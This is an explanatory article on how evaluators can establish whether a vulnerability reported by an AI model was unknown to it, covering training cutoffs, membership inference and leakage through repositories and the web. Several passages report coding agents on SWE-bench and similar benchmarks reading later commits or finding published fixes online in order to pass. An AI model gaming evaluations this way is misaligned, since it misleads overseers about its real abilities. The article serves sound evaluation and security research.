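# How to establish that a vulnerability found by an AI was unknown to the model

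## What a claim of discovery asserts, and how it can be false

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading another user's files, crashing a server or taking over the machine. Researchers have long looked for such flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which is feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Large language models now look for them too. Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

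Announcing that an AI discovered a vulnerability implies that the vulnerability was new. A language model's training data can include a great deal of writing about old bugs. When a model reports a flaw as new, the bug report can look the same whether the model worked out the flaw from the code in front of it or had already seen it during training, in an advisory, a bug tracker, a fix that nobody labelled as a security fix, or another program that contains the same code.

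Telling these cases apart requires a few terms. Open-source projects keep their code in a repository that stores its history of changes. Each change is a commit, and a commit that repairs a fault is a patch. The upstream is the project that maintains the original source code, as distinct from people who copy or package it. A publicly listed vulnerability usually has a CVE identifier, a catalogue number made up of a year and a serial number. CVE-2026-4747, for instance, identifies a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Its catalogue entry is MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026). The FreeBSD project reserved the number on 24 March 2026 and published the entry two days later, with a link to its own advisory.

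A flaw can be public before the CVE catalogue describes it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the entry for a flaw in the SQLite database engine, lists the flaw as public on 27 June 2025, but the entry was not published until 15 July. Someone who searched the catalogue in the first week of July would have found no description and could have called the bug new in good faith.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that neither the maintainers nor the public knew of when someone found it. An N-day is already public but can still be exploited on the many machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

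### Three claims inside the word "new"

Someone who calls a vulnerability new may mean that it was unknown to the public, to the maintainers, or to the model. Each claim requires different evidence. Whether the public knew depends on what had been published. Maintainers may also have learned of it from private reports and closed mailing lists, which outsiders cannot search. Whether the model knew depends on its training and on what it could read while it worked, and maintainers cannot vouch for either.

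| Situation | Did the public know? | Did the maintainers know? | Had the model met the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model works out, from code alone, a bug published after its training ended | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two groups report the same bug within days, before any fix is public | No | Yes, from the first report on | Not through either report |
| Attackers hold a flaw and keep it to themselves | No | No | Not through their knowledge of it |
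| A model recognises a defect that another project repaired years ago in the same code | Not in this program | Not in this program | Yes, through the other project's fix |

Google's *A summer of security* describes the SQLite flaw as "known only to threat actors" when Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding agent, discovered it. That makes it a zero-day in the sense above, although attackers already knew of it. The case also shows how loosely the word "discovered" can be used. Google wrote that the agent started from the company's own threat intelligence, and the catalogue entry credits a human analyst, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

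Whether the bug exists is a separate question from whether the model already knew about it, and has to be answered first. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) a scan of curl's code with Mythos that produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his security team accepted one, rejected three as false positives and classed the other as an ordinary bug. A proof of concept, meaning an input or program that triggers the bug, can settle whether a bug is real, but it doesn't show where the model got the idea.

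### Recall and rediscovery

Recall means producing a finding from information learned in training about that bug or a near-identical one. Rediscovery means finding a bug that others already knew of, whether by recall or by independent analysis. People tend to treat the two as the same, which leads to mistakes because either can happen without the other. A model can rediscover a public bug through independent analysis. It can also recall a defect from one program and report it in another where nobody had noticed it.

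Rediscovery without recall seems to be common. In April 2026, the Linux kernel developer greg k-h (2026) described on a public security mailing list how different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. He was replying to a developer who had seen independent groups using language models report the same bug during its embargo, the period when maintainers keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) estimates that such duplicates account for "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program. A private report a few days old cannot have been in the training data of a model already in use, so these models did not learn the bugs from one another's reports. They could still all have drawn on older text about a related defect, and counting duplicates cannot rule that out.

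Some reports arrive after the bug has been fixed. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) recounts that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list. In a longer extract on SoylentNews, he adds that people spend their time replying that a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago". It is false to claim that such a bug was unknown to the public or to the maintainers, though the model's analysis may still be good.

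A more controlled comparison, however, found little overlap between models. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which the vendor Echo ran three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, on the same versions of three open-source projects, with the same search framework and validation. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one issue was found by all three models, another 20 were found by two, and the remaining 100 were found by one model each. This need not contradict the maintainers, who receive findings from everyone's runs over months, whereas Echo compared one limited set. But it does mean that one should not assume a second model would have found the same bug, or treat a failure to reproduce a finding as a sign that the first model had prior knowledge of the bug.

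The opposite mistake is to infer that a model recalled a text just because the text was in its training data. *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a flyingpenguin blog post, notes that another project had fixed the same code years earlier, asserts that this fix was in Mythos's training data, and concludes that the discovery was "just retrieval". Even if the fix was in the training data, the conclusion holds only if the model also retained the information and used it in this run.

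There is some evidence that those steps often fail. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) tested language models on 834 samples of Linux kernel code, some from before the models' training cutoff and some from after. Contamination gave no measurable advantage, and 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable memorisation signal. This was partly because, in many of those samples, the vulnerable function was absent from the data or matched to the wrong entry. The finding therefore partly reflects loose labels for contamination. It also concerns models that classify code samples, which is a different task from an agent searching a repository for hours.

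A model's failure to find a bug is also weak evidence that the bug was unknown to it. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models whose training cutoffs were uncertain on recently disclosed flaws in four web plugins. No model found one flaw that had been public since 15 September 2025, which the study takes as a sign that no leakage had occurred. This result is some reason to think the models had not absorbed that disclosure, but it is little evidence about flaws published earlier. A model may also fail to bring up something in its training data.

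### The argument that a zero-day must be genuine

Anthropic addresses these problems by testing on zero-days. It came to this approach while testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the Firefox browser. The model reproduced a high percentage of historical CVEs in old versions of Firefox, but some of those bugs might have been in its training data, so Anthropic could not tell how far to trust the result. It then moved the test to the current version and looked for unreported bugs.

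In the April post Carlini and colleagues make the reasoning general. Mythos Preview had come close to the ceiling of their benchmarks, and a score on known vulnerabilities can reflect memory as easily as skill. A zero-day, they argue, removes the difficulty. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A zero-day is a bug that nobody previously knew to exist.
2. Nobody writes about a bug that nobody knows of, so the training data contains no description of it.
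3. The model therefore cannot have remembered it, and its discovery "must be genuine".

The argument is weakest at its first step, where the evaluator labels a bug a zero-day. The evaluator never observes that a bug was unknown, only that a search found no earlier report. That search can miss an old mailing-list message, a test case, or a commit with an uninformative title. If such a record exists, the bug was not a zero-day, and the model may have read the text that the evaluator missed. The argument therefore rules out this particular contamination only for true zero-days, and it cannot establish that a given bug is one.

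Copied code causes a deeper problem, because a text may already describe the defect behind a bug that nobody knew of. Suppose two projects share a piece of code, and one fixes a defect in it and writes up the fix while the other keeps the faulty version. If nobody knows that the second project is vulnerable, its bug meets the definition of a zero-day, even though a description of the defect exists under the first project's name. Critics have raised this objection to the claim in the April post that CVE-2026-4747 was an autonomous discovery.

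How much of the argument still holds depends on the bug. The OpenBSD flaw arises only when three things occur together: a missing check on the start of a range, a list with a single entry, and an overflow in a comparison of two numbers. A text about another program is unlikely to reveal that combination unless the program shares the code. An unchecked copy into a fixed-size buffer is a much more common mistake, so the evaluator has more texts to check.

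The April post also directly observes the problem that zero-days are meant to avoid. In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues report that when they asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux kernel vulnerabilities, it referred in a few cases to previously published walkthroughs, such as one for CVE-2024-1086. This doesn't contradict the argument about discovery, because the task was to exploit known bugs. If the model worked offline, as it did in the post's bug-hunting set-up, the walkthroughs must have come from training. The footnote is useful evidence because the model mentioned them, but a model could draw on the same walkthroughs without leaving such a trace.

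Elsewhere in the post, the same team grants that prior knowledge of N-days could "conceivably" have helped the model with the exploits described there. They doubt it, because the model wrote similarly sophisticated exploits for new bugs. That is fair evidence that the model can write such exploits without prior knowledge, provided the new bugs really were new to it. But the model could still have used prior knowledge in a particular run, even if it didn't need to.

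### The routes by which knowledge reaches a finding

Five routes need checking, and a single finding can involve more than one of them.

- A public report describes this very bug. It may be an advisory, an entry in a bug tracker, a mailing-list message or a blog post, and it need not have a CVE identifier.
- A silent fix is a code change that removes a vulnerability without being labelled as a security fix. The change itself shows what was wrong to anyone who compares the code before and after.
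- A code clone is a piece of code copied, with or without edits, from another project or from a common ancestor. A report or fix for one copy then describes the defect in the others.
- A similar bug is a public flaw of the same pattern in code that is not a copy.
- Material read during the run can include the project's history, its comments, its list of past vulnerabilities and, if the model has access, the web.

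Bugs found by AI systems can enter the public record in places that are easy to miss. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues published three bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in open-source programs and that had already been patched. Joe (2026), in a message to a security mailing list about fixes that lacked CVEs, traced the patches to public commits. The commit for Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files, pointed to a bug entry closed to the public, and no release yet contained the fix. A later model could be trained on that commit and then "discover" the flaw in an older copy of Ghostscript, and an evaluator who searched only the CVE catalogue would find no record of it.

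Prior knowledge of similar bugs is the hardest kind to judge, because it is also a large part of ordinary expertise. Stenberg observes that AI tools have so far found new instances of established kinds of error, but no new kinds. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues point out that human researchers mostly work that way too. The danger of unchecked string copies is general knowledge, and using it should not count as recall of a particular bug. Using a description of the same mistake in a function with the same purpose and nearly the same structure may count as recall. There is no sharp line between these cases, so a verdict has to state how similar the closest publicly known bug is.

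The Ghostscript bug is an example of reading during the run combined with similarity. Claude first tried fuzzing and manual analysis without success. It then read the project's commit history, found a security-relevant change, worked out what the change had fixed, and looked for other places that called the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program. Cutting the machine off from the internet would not have prevented this, because the commit history comes with the repository. The curl scan had similar help. According to its method note, the search for variants started from curl's own list of past vulnerabilities, and the project had published 188 CVEs by then.

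Neither case is cheating. Human researchers study old fixes for the same reason, and the model still had to find the spot the maintainers had overlooked. But the Ghostscript result is accurately described as using a known fix to find a place that still needed it, which is a narrower claim than finding a flaw with no lead.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a model recalls vulnerabilities or finds them by analysing code matters most for predicting what it will do next. A model that mainly recalls will do well on old, much-discussed software and worse on code that nobody has written about, such as a company's private systems or a program released last week. A model that analyses code can be expected to carry its ability over to such code. Anthropic decided against general release of Mythos Preview and urged defenders to prepare for models like it, and the case for both is stronger if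 the findings show analysis. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues put the cost of a thousand runs over OpenBSD at under $20,000, for the 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings. That figure helps estimate the cost of searching unfamiliar code only if the findings did not rest on memory.

Recall across programs is also a capability, and a dangerous one if misused. A model that recognises an old defect in a forgotten copy of the code has found a real vulnerability, and could do the same across thousands of repositories. This shows that the model can match known defects to new places, an ability limited roughly to defects that have been documented.

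The origin of the finding matters very little to a defender who runs the affected software, because the vulnerability needs a patch either way. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues note that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from N-days, where attackers work from the published fix, and they describe Mythos Preview turning one public Linux bug into a working exploit in under a day for less than $2,000. An earlier record of the vulnerability makes patching more urgent, since attackers could have read it too. If the defect came from copied code, the defender also has to check which other programs contain the same copy.

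## What the training data could have contained

A model cannot have learned of a vulnerability in training from a report published after training ended. An evaluator can therefore start by comparing the last date new text could have entered the training data with the date the vulnerability first became public, though both dates are harder to establish than they appear.

### Stated cutoffs

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say a model's training data contains little or nothing. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". *Claude Opus 5* gives May 2026 for both, for a model released on 24 July. *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both, for a model released on 1 September. Where the two dates differ, the evaluator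 needs the training-data date, because the training data can include an advisory from a month it otherwise barely covers.

A second source is the summary of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish on an official template (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The template has a field for the latest date on which the provider collected training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026 as that date for some datasets and as the end of its web crawler's collection period. That is two months later than the cutoff on the model's own page.

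The two dates may be compatible, with the cutoff describing most of the text and the July date describing a smaller amount added near the end, but Anthropic doesn't identify the late datasets. An evaluator who wants to rule out exposure should use the later date. If the developer has published no summary, the evaluator can use the release date, since that version of the model cannot have been trained on anything written afterwards.

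Many summaries are missing. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* notes that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The summaries are also too coarse to show whether a particular advisory was in the data. Anthropic reports more than ten trillion tokens of text for Opus 5 (a token is a word or a piece of one). It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and datasets from GitHub, where many projects host their code. Any public commit or advisory from before the cutoff could therefore have been included. OpenAI lists more than a million hours of audio for GPT-6 Astra, some of it instructional and partly in the form of transcripts, so a bug explained only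 in a recorded conference talk could also have reached the model as text.

### Later training stages

Developers first pretrain a model on its largest body of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant. A cutoff that describes pretraining can leave out newer material used in post-training. Anthropic (2026) states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training" and that its data may include users' feedback, their bug reports about the product, and other data they have agreed to share. For Opus 5, Anthropic adds that the data may include chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it, and data derived from its employees' use of internal models.

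Training data can include text that was never public. Suppose a maintainer uses an AI assistant to debug an unreported flaw and has agreed to share the session for training. The flaw could then be in a later model's training data even though a search of the public record would not find it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened with a particular bug. Evaluators can at least avoid causing it by not sharing the sessions in which they test a model on an unpatched bug, since sharing them may make the bug unusable for testing the next model.

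Asking a model about recent events is a poor way to find its training cutoff, because its answers may come from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation. For example, the developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt, which describes events of June and July 2026 and notes that they fall after the training cutoff.

### Effective cutoffs

A model may know a source mainly from copies much older than its stated cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined the effective cutoff of a model for a given source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They measured the match by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For a text of *n* tokens *x*₁ … *x*ₙ it is

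perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) · Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁) ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The team took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they averaged a model's perplexity over the articles, leaving out the most extreme values. The month with the lowest average was the effective cutoff.

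Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, best matched Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched articles as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. New Common Crawl collections contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences.

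Even if a developer excluded a site, the training data may still contain copies of its content. The developers of the Falcon models removed everything hosted on wikipedia.org from the web data, but copies of the articles on other sites stayed in. Content from an excluded bug tracker or mailing list could also remain if other sites mirror it.

An early effective cutoff does not show that a vulnerability was absent from the training data. RedPajama was trained on the 2023 articles, even though it matched the 2019 versions better. The effective cutoff estimates which version a model matches best, not the latest version it was trained on, so the later date must still be the boundary. A model may likewise match the old, vulnerable version of a source file better than the repaired one, although Cheng and colleagues tested encyclopedia and news articles, not code. Their method also became unreliable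 with as few as 50 documents per month, so it might date a model's knowledge of a whole advisory archive but not of a single advisory.

### The age of the code and the age of the report

The training cutoff is compared with the date of the earliest prior record, meaning any public trace of the same defect that predates the finding. A bug officially reported after the cutoff may have a record from before the cutoff, such as a silent fix, a note on another project's copy of the code, or a crash that a user posted without realising it was a security problem. CVE entries can also appear late, as with the SQLite flaw that was public 18 days before its entry appeared.

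The age of the code matters indirectly, because old code has usually been copied more often and more people have had the chance to notice the defect and write about it. The code behind the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw had ample time to enter training data. But most copies of vulnerable code present it as code that works, so a model could have trained on the code without encountering any description of the flaw.

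Bugs in very new code give the evaluator less to rule out, as the table shows.

| When the code was written | Earliest report found for this program | What training could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | The code and a description of this very bug |
| Before the cutoff | After the model's release | The code, and possibly an earlier report that the search missed or a description of the defect in a copy |
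| After the model's release | After the model's release | Descriptions of the same defect in older code that the new code copies or resembles |

The last row still leaves some doubt, because programmers repeat one another's code so much. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured what share of the seven-token sequences in samples held out of the Pile's training set also occurred in that set. The average was 76.9% for GitHub and 32.5% for Wikipedia. Sequences that short don't describe a bug, but the overlap shows that a model may already have seen much of the text in a new file.

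### Searching an open corpus

Dates only establish what could have been in the training data, but for a few models anyone can check what was in it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in that data. For the largest OLMo model covered in the paper, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

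OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which is built on a suffix array. The array treats the whole corpus as one long string and lists the text from each position to the end, in dictionary order. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a search can find them by repeatedly halving the range to search. A list of 4.6 trillion entries takes just over 40 halvings. If the exact phrase does not occur, the entries on either side of where it would be show how much of its beginning does. OLMoTrace runs this search from each position in an answer, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

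The tool suits prose better than code. Its matches cannot run past a full stop or a line break, so in a program they are usually limited to one line. It keeps only the matches with the rarest tokens, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves at most ten documents for each. It can therefore miss a relevant document that is in the corpus. For checking a vulnerability, it is better to search the underlying index directly for the function's name, a distinctive line from it, the title of the fix and the advisory number.

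If the search found only the vulnerable function, the model could have been trained on the code. If it also found the fix, the model could have been trained on text that revealed the flaw, provided that the text included the code before and after the change or explained the change. An advisory would have described the flaw in plain words. None of these hits shows that the model retained or used the text, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the output.

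A miss is evidence that the exact wording was absent, since the index covers the full training data. It is much weaker evidence that the defect was absent, because a paraphrase or an edited copy would not match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets with renamed identifiers (the names of variables and functions). Each new name breaks a match in two. The tool still did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. Beyond 15 tokens, the remaining fragments were so common that the true source no longer came first, and the tool fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a standard ranking score. Projects that copy code often rename things in it, so the evaluator should also search for parts that tend to survive copying, such as unusual constants and error messages.

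The bug reports in dispute usually come from Claude and GPT models, whose training data is closed. An open corpus can serve as a limited substitute. Duan and colleagues observe that independently collected datasets overlap, since their makers all gather what is on the web. If an advisory appears in an open corpus, a closed model from the same period or later could easily have been trained on it too. Its absence is only weak evidence that a model trained on more data from more sources never saw it.

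### Membership inference

When the training data is closed, one can try to infer its contents from the model. Membership inference tests use a model's probabilities to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test computes the text's loss (the logarithm of the perplexity above) and classifies the text as training data if the loss is below a threshold. A low loss can also mean that the text is easy to predict, so other tests correct for this. One subtracts the loss under a second model, another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and a third compares the loss with that of slightly altered versions of the text. A fourth uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a text has fewer very unlikely tokens if the model was trained on it.

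Duan and colleagues ran these five tests on the Pythia models, which are known to have been trained on the Pile, so they could check the answers. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. All five tests stayed below 0.6 in every domain except GitHub, where the best result was about 0.72, which still means ranking roughly three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

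"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why tests for whether a document was in the training data perform poorly. The first is that developers train on an enormous amount of text and go through it about once, so a single document leaves little trace. The tests improved in experiments with models that had gone through their data several times. The second is that the line between seen and unseen text is blurred, because many phrases in an unseen document also occur in the training data.

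The team also changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data. The tests then classified these texts as unseen, often with more confidence than texts that really were unseen. An evaluator who tests the current wording of an advisory could therefore get a confident "unseen" result for a model that was trained on last year's version.

Duan and colleagues attribute the better results of earlier studies to the dates of the texts compared. Those studies compared training texts with outside texts written later, so the test could succeed by detecting differences in wording between the two periods. Evaluators risk the same mistake if they compare advisories from before a training cutoff with advisories from after it.

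More recent work has improved the tests, but they still can't be used on a single bug. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that they work only on many documents together, because the weak signals from each paragraph add up. That might reveal whether a developer had trained on a project's whole mailing list, but not whether one message was included. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested whether the earlier attacks had been too weak. It applied one of the strongest known attacks, which requires training many reference models for comparison, to models of up to a billion parameters. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outside evaluator cannot train dozens of copies of a frontier model, and may not have access to the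 probabilities that the simpler tests need. Membership inference therefore can't establish whether a single advisory was in the training data.

### What one missed bug can show

The web-plugin study, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, could establish neither the cutoffs nor the contents of its six models' training data. It assumed that the data ended in the first or second quarter of 2025. The flaws it tested were in plugins for the website software WordPress and became public between 15 September and 27 October of that year. No model found one of the flaws, in a plugin called Responsive Lightbox, and the study took this as a sign that nothing had leaked into the training data.

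The flaw was a sensible choice because it had been public at least as long as the other three. The models also had 90 runs in all, with five prompts and three rounds each, so bad luck in a single run does not explain the result.

But the study offers a good explanation unrelated to training data. The plugin makes the user's input safe, then alters it in a way that makes it dangerous again. Models that examined this code saw the first step and concluded that an attack was impossible. The flaw also works only if an administrator has switched on an option that is off by default, which may have led models to skip the code. A model with no prior knowledge of the flaw would therefore probably miss it.

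How strongly the miss suggests that the notice was absent from the training data depends on how often a model that *had* trained on the notice would also miss the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a model learns nothing usable from four in five of the notices it trains on, and that a model without prior knowledge always misses this flaw. If an evaluator initially thought it 50% likely that the notice was in the training data, the miss should lower that to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1), or about 44%. The miss would be strong evidence only if models reliably found flaws they had read about, and the Linux kernel study *Calibration Without Comprehension* gives reason to doubt that they do.

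The inference is also too broad. Contamination matters most for the three flaws that models did find, and each of those had its own notice, which may have spread differently. For example, each of the six models found the path traversal flaw in the plugin formgent at least once. That flaw lets an outsider reach files that should be off limits. Failure on Responsive Lightbox is almost no evidence of whether their training data described the formgent flaw. The six models also come from five developers and don't share one training set, so a pooled result could hide a late cutoff in one of them.

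The assumed cutoff was too early for one of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest detection rate in the study. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that this model was trained on data up to August 2025. All four disclosures still came later, which supports the study's conclusion better than the missed flaw does. But the margin shrinks from at least eleven weeks to about two, and any fix or discussion that appeared before the official notice could have been in the training data.

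The clearest leak in the study occurred in preliminary tests, when some of the agents went online and found the published vulnerability reports. The researchers then added an instruction not to browse. A training cutoff date does not prevent this kind of leak, because the model can read the reports during the run.

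## Recording the run: code version, access and proof of date

An agent is a language model that runs commands, opens files and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task. Anything it reads can give it the answer, so the evaluator has to decide before the search what the agent can access and check afterwards what it did access. The evaluator does this check using the run log, the full record of what the model read, ran and wrote during the search.

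### Conditions to fix before the search

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down:

- the exact version of the model, because a later version under the same name may have newer training data;
- the exact commit of the code, because "the latest version" of an active project can change several times a day;
- the full prompt, including any hint about where to look;
- the tools, and the version of the software that connects the model to them;
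- the network access;
- the planned number of runs and the budget.

In their April post on Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues describe a simple set-up. They put the program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems. Inside it they run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess.

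To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the team tells each agent to focus on a different file. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and the agents start with the highest-rated files. At the end, another agent checks whether each reported bug is "real and interesting", but not whether it is already known.

The file assignment matters to anyone who repeats the search. If agents go through hundreds of files, as they did for FreeBSD, the assignment is only a small hint to the model. An evaluator who runs the model only on the vulnerable file gives it a much bigger hint than it had originally.

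The number of runs matters because a single successful run can mislead. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, since nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. The evaluator also needs the logs of the failed runs, which show how often the model missed the bug and what it had read each time.

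Anthropic has published only some of these conditions for CVE-2026-4747. The table draws on the April post and on the bug's entry in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*.

| Condition | What Anthropic published for the FreeBSD run |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, without an exact version |
| Code version | A range of affected releases and branches; the field for the target commit is empty |
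| Prompt | A paraphrase: find a vulnerability, and write exploits to help rank the bugs |
| Tools | Claude Code, the source code and a running copy of the program |
| Network | None from inside the container |
| Runs and cost | Several hours over hundreds of files, with no number of runs and no cost |

The lack of network access is the most useful entry, because it rules out the leak seen in the web-plugin study, where agents found the published reports online. Evaluators who copy the set-up should also check any search tool the agent has, because such tools can run on the model provider's servers, where the container's restrictions don't apply.

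### How the repository can supply the answer

Git, which most open-source projects use to store their history, keeps every version of the code in one place. Checking out an old commit restores the old files, but the later commits usually stay on the disk, and an agent can print them with an ordinary command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes reading these commits from contamination of the training data, because the model doesn't need to have memorised anything.

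The SWE-bench benchmark gives agents real bug reports from GitHub and uses hidden tests to grade their repairs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) recounts that agents on SWE-bench ran Git commands to read later commits, some of which contained the official fix. Researchers then documented the same behaviour on several other benchmarks.

Attempts to remove the later history can fail without anyone noticing. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software that built the containers for a multilingual version of the benchmark had cleaned the Python projects but not the others, where it cut the link to the online repository but left the local history in place. The researchers removed that history and retested eight models on 300 tasks. No model scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.

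Web access can expose more fixes than the Git history does. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. A model read the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, without being told which runs had passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the Git history in 9%. Of the successful repairs, 63% relied on a fix the agent had retrieved.

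These figures probably overstate the danger for a bug hunt. On a repair benchmark, the agent has a description of the bug and sometimes the number of the fix, so it knows what to search for. An agent hunting for unknown bugs has neither, but it can still list recent commits and pick out those that mention an overflow or add a check.

The problem remains even when the agent searches the newest version, because projects often maintain several branches, or parallel versions, in one repository. Maintainers may repair the main branch weeks before they repair an older release, and an agent searching the older release could read the repair. This seems unlikely for CVE-2026-4747, because Anthropic reported to FreeBSD that the faulty buffer was unchanged on five branches, including the main one.

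Other files can reveal a bug as well:

- **Tests.** Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, note that developers often add tests when they fix a bug. If the evaluator combines old source code with the current tests, a test may show exactly which input causes the failure.
- **Changelogs and advisories.** A project may ship a list of past flaws with its code, and a library copied into the project may bring its own.
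- **The evaluator's notes.** Le and colleagues warn that an agent with overly broad permissions can open files about the bug that were meant only for grading.
- **Newer installed software.** Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, using the copy installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, and this pushed it towards looking for the fix.

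Evaluators can clean a repository in two ways. Cursor deletes the whole history before the run and starts a new repository with a single commit. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* keeps the history up to the chosen commit but removes the links to online copies and the names that point to later work. The second method needs an extra check because a commit can stay on the disk after the branch name pointing to it is deleted. *Coding or Cheating?* notes that newer clean-up efforts also remove these leftover commits.

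Deleting the entire history is safer if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can find a bug from the code alone. Keeping the earlier history is closer to how human researchers work, but it lets the model use old fixes as leads.

Cursor also blocks network access by default, except to a list of package registries, the sites from which software downloads its components. Jain calls this a best-effort control. For a vulnerability search, even this access may be too broad, because a registry may host a fixed version of the program under test.

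### A lead from an old fix: Ghostscript

In the Ghostscript case, the version history helped a model find a bug even though the history did not contain the fix for it. Carlini and colleagues, who published this work in February 2026, put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them.

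Claude found the new bug through an old security fix in the commit history. According to Cyber Security News, that fix had added a bounds check to font-handling code to confirm that data fits in the memory set aside for it. A call in the file gdevpsfx.c still lacked the check.

Press coverage can blur this order. The Axios article *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude discovered the flaw and then checked whether a similar bug existed elsewhere, which sounds like two discoveries. In the original account, the maintainers had already fixed the first flaw, and only the similar one was new.

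The same February post describes how Claude used a different method to find a bug in OpenSC, a program for smart cards. Claude searched the code for functions that programmers often misuse and found several unchecked string operations in a row. Both this bug and the Ghostscript bug were in existing code and, as far as anyone knows, new to the maintainers. But Claude started from a specific earlier fix in Ghostscript, and from general knowledge about a dangerous function in OpenSC. The finished bug reports may not show that difference, so the evaluator has to look for it in the run log.

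### What to look for in the run log

Each source of help tends to leave its own trace.

| Source of help | Trace in the log |
|---|---|
| A later fix in the repository | A command that prints commits newer than the version under test, or commits from another branch |
| An earlier fix of a similar bug | A command that prints the old fix, then a search for other uses of the same function |
| A test, changelog or advisory | The file's contents, before the model first describes the flaw |
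| The web | A request to a website, or results from a search tool |
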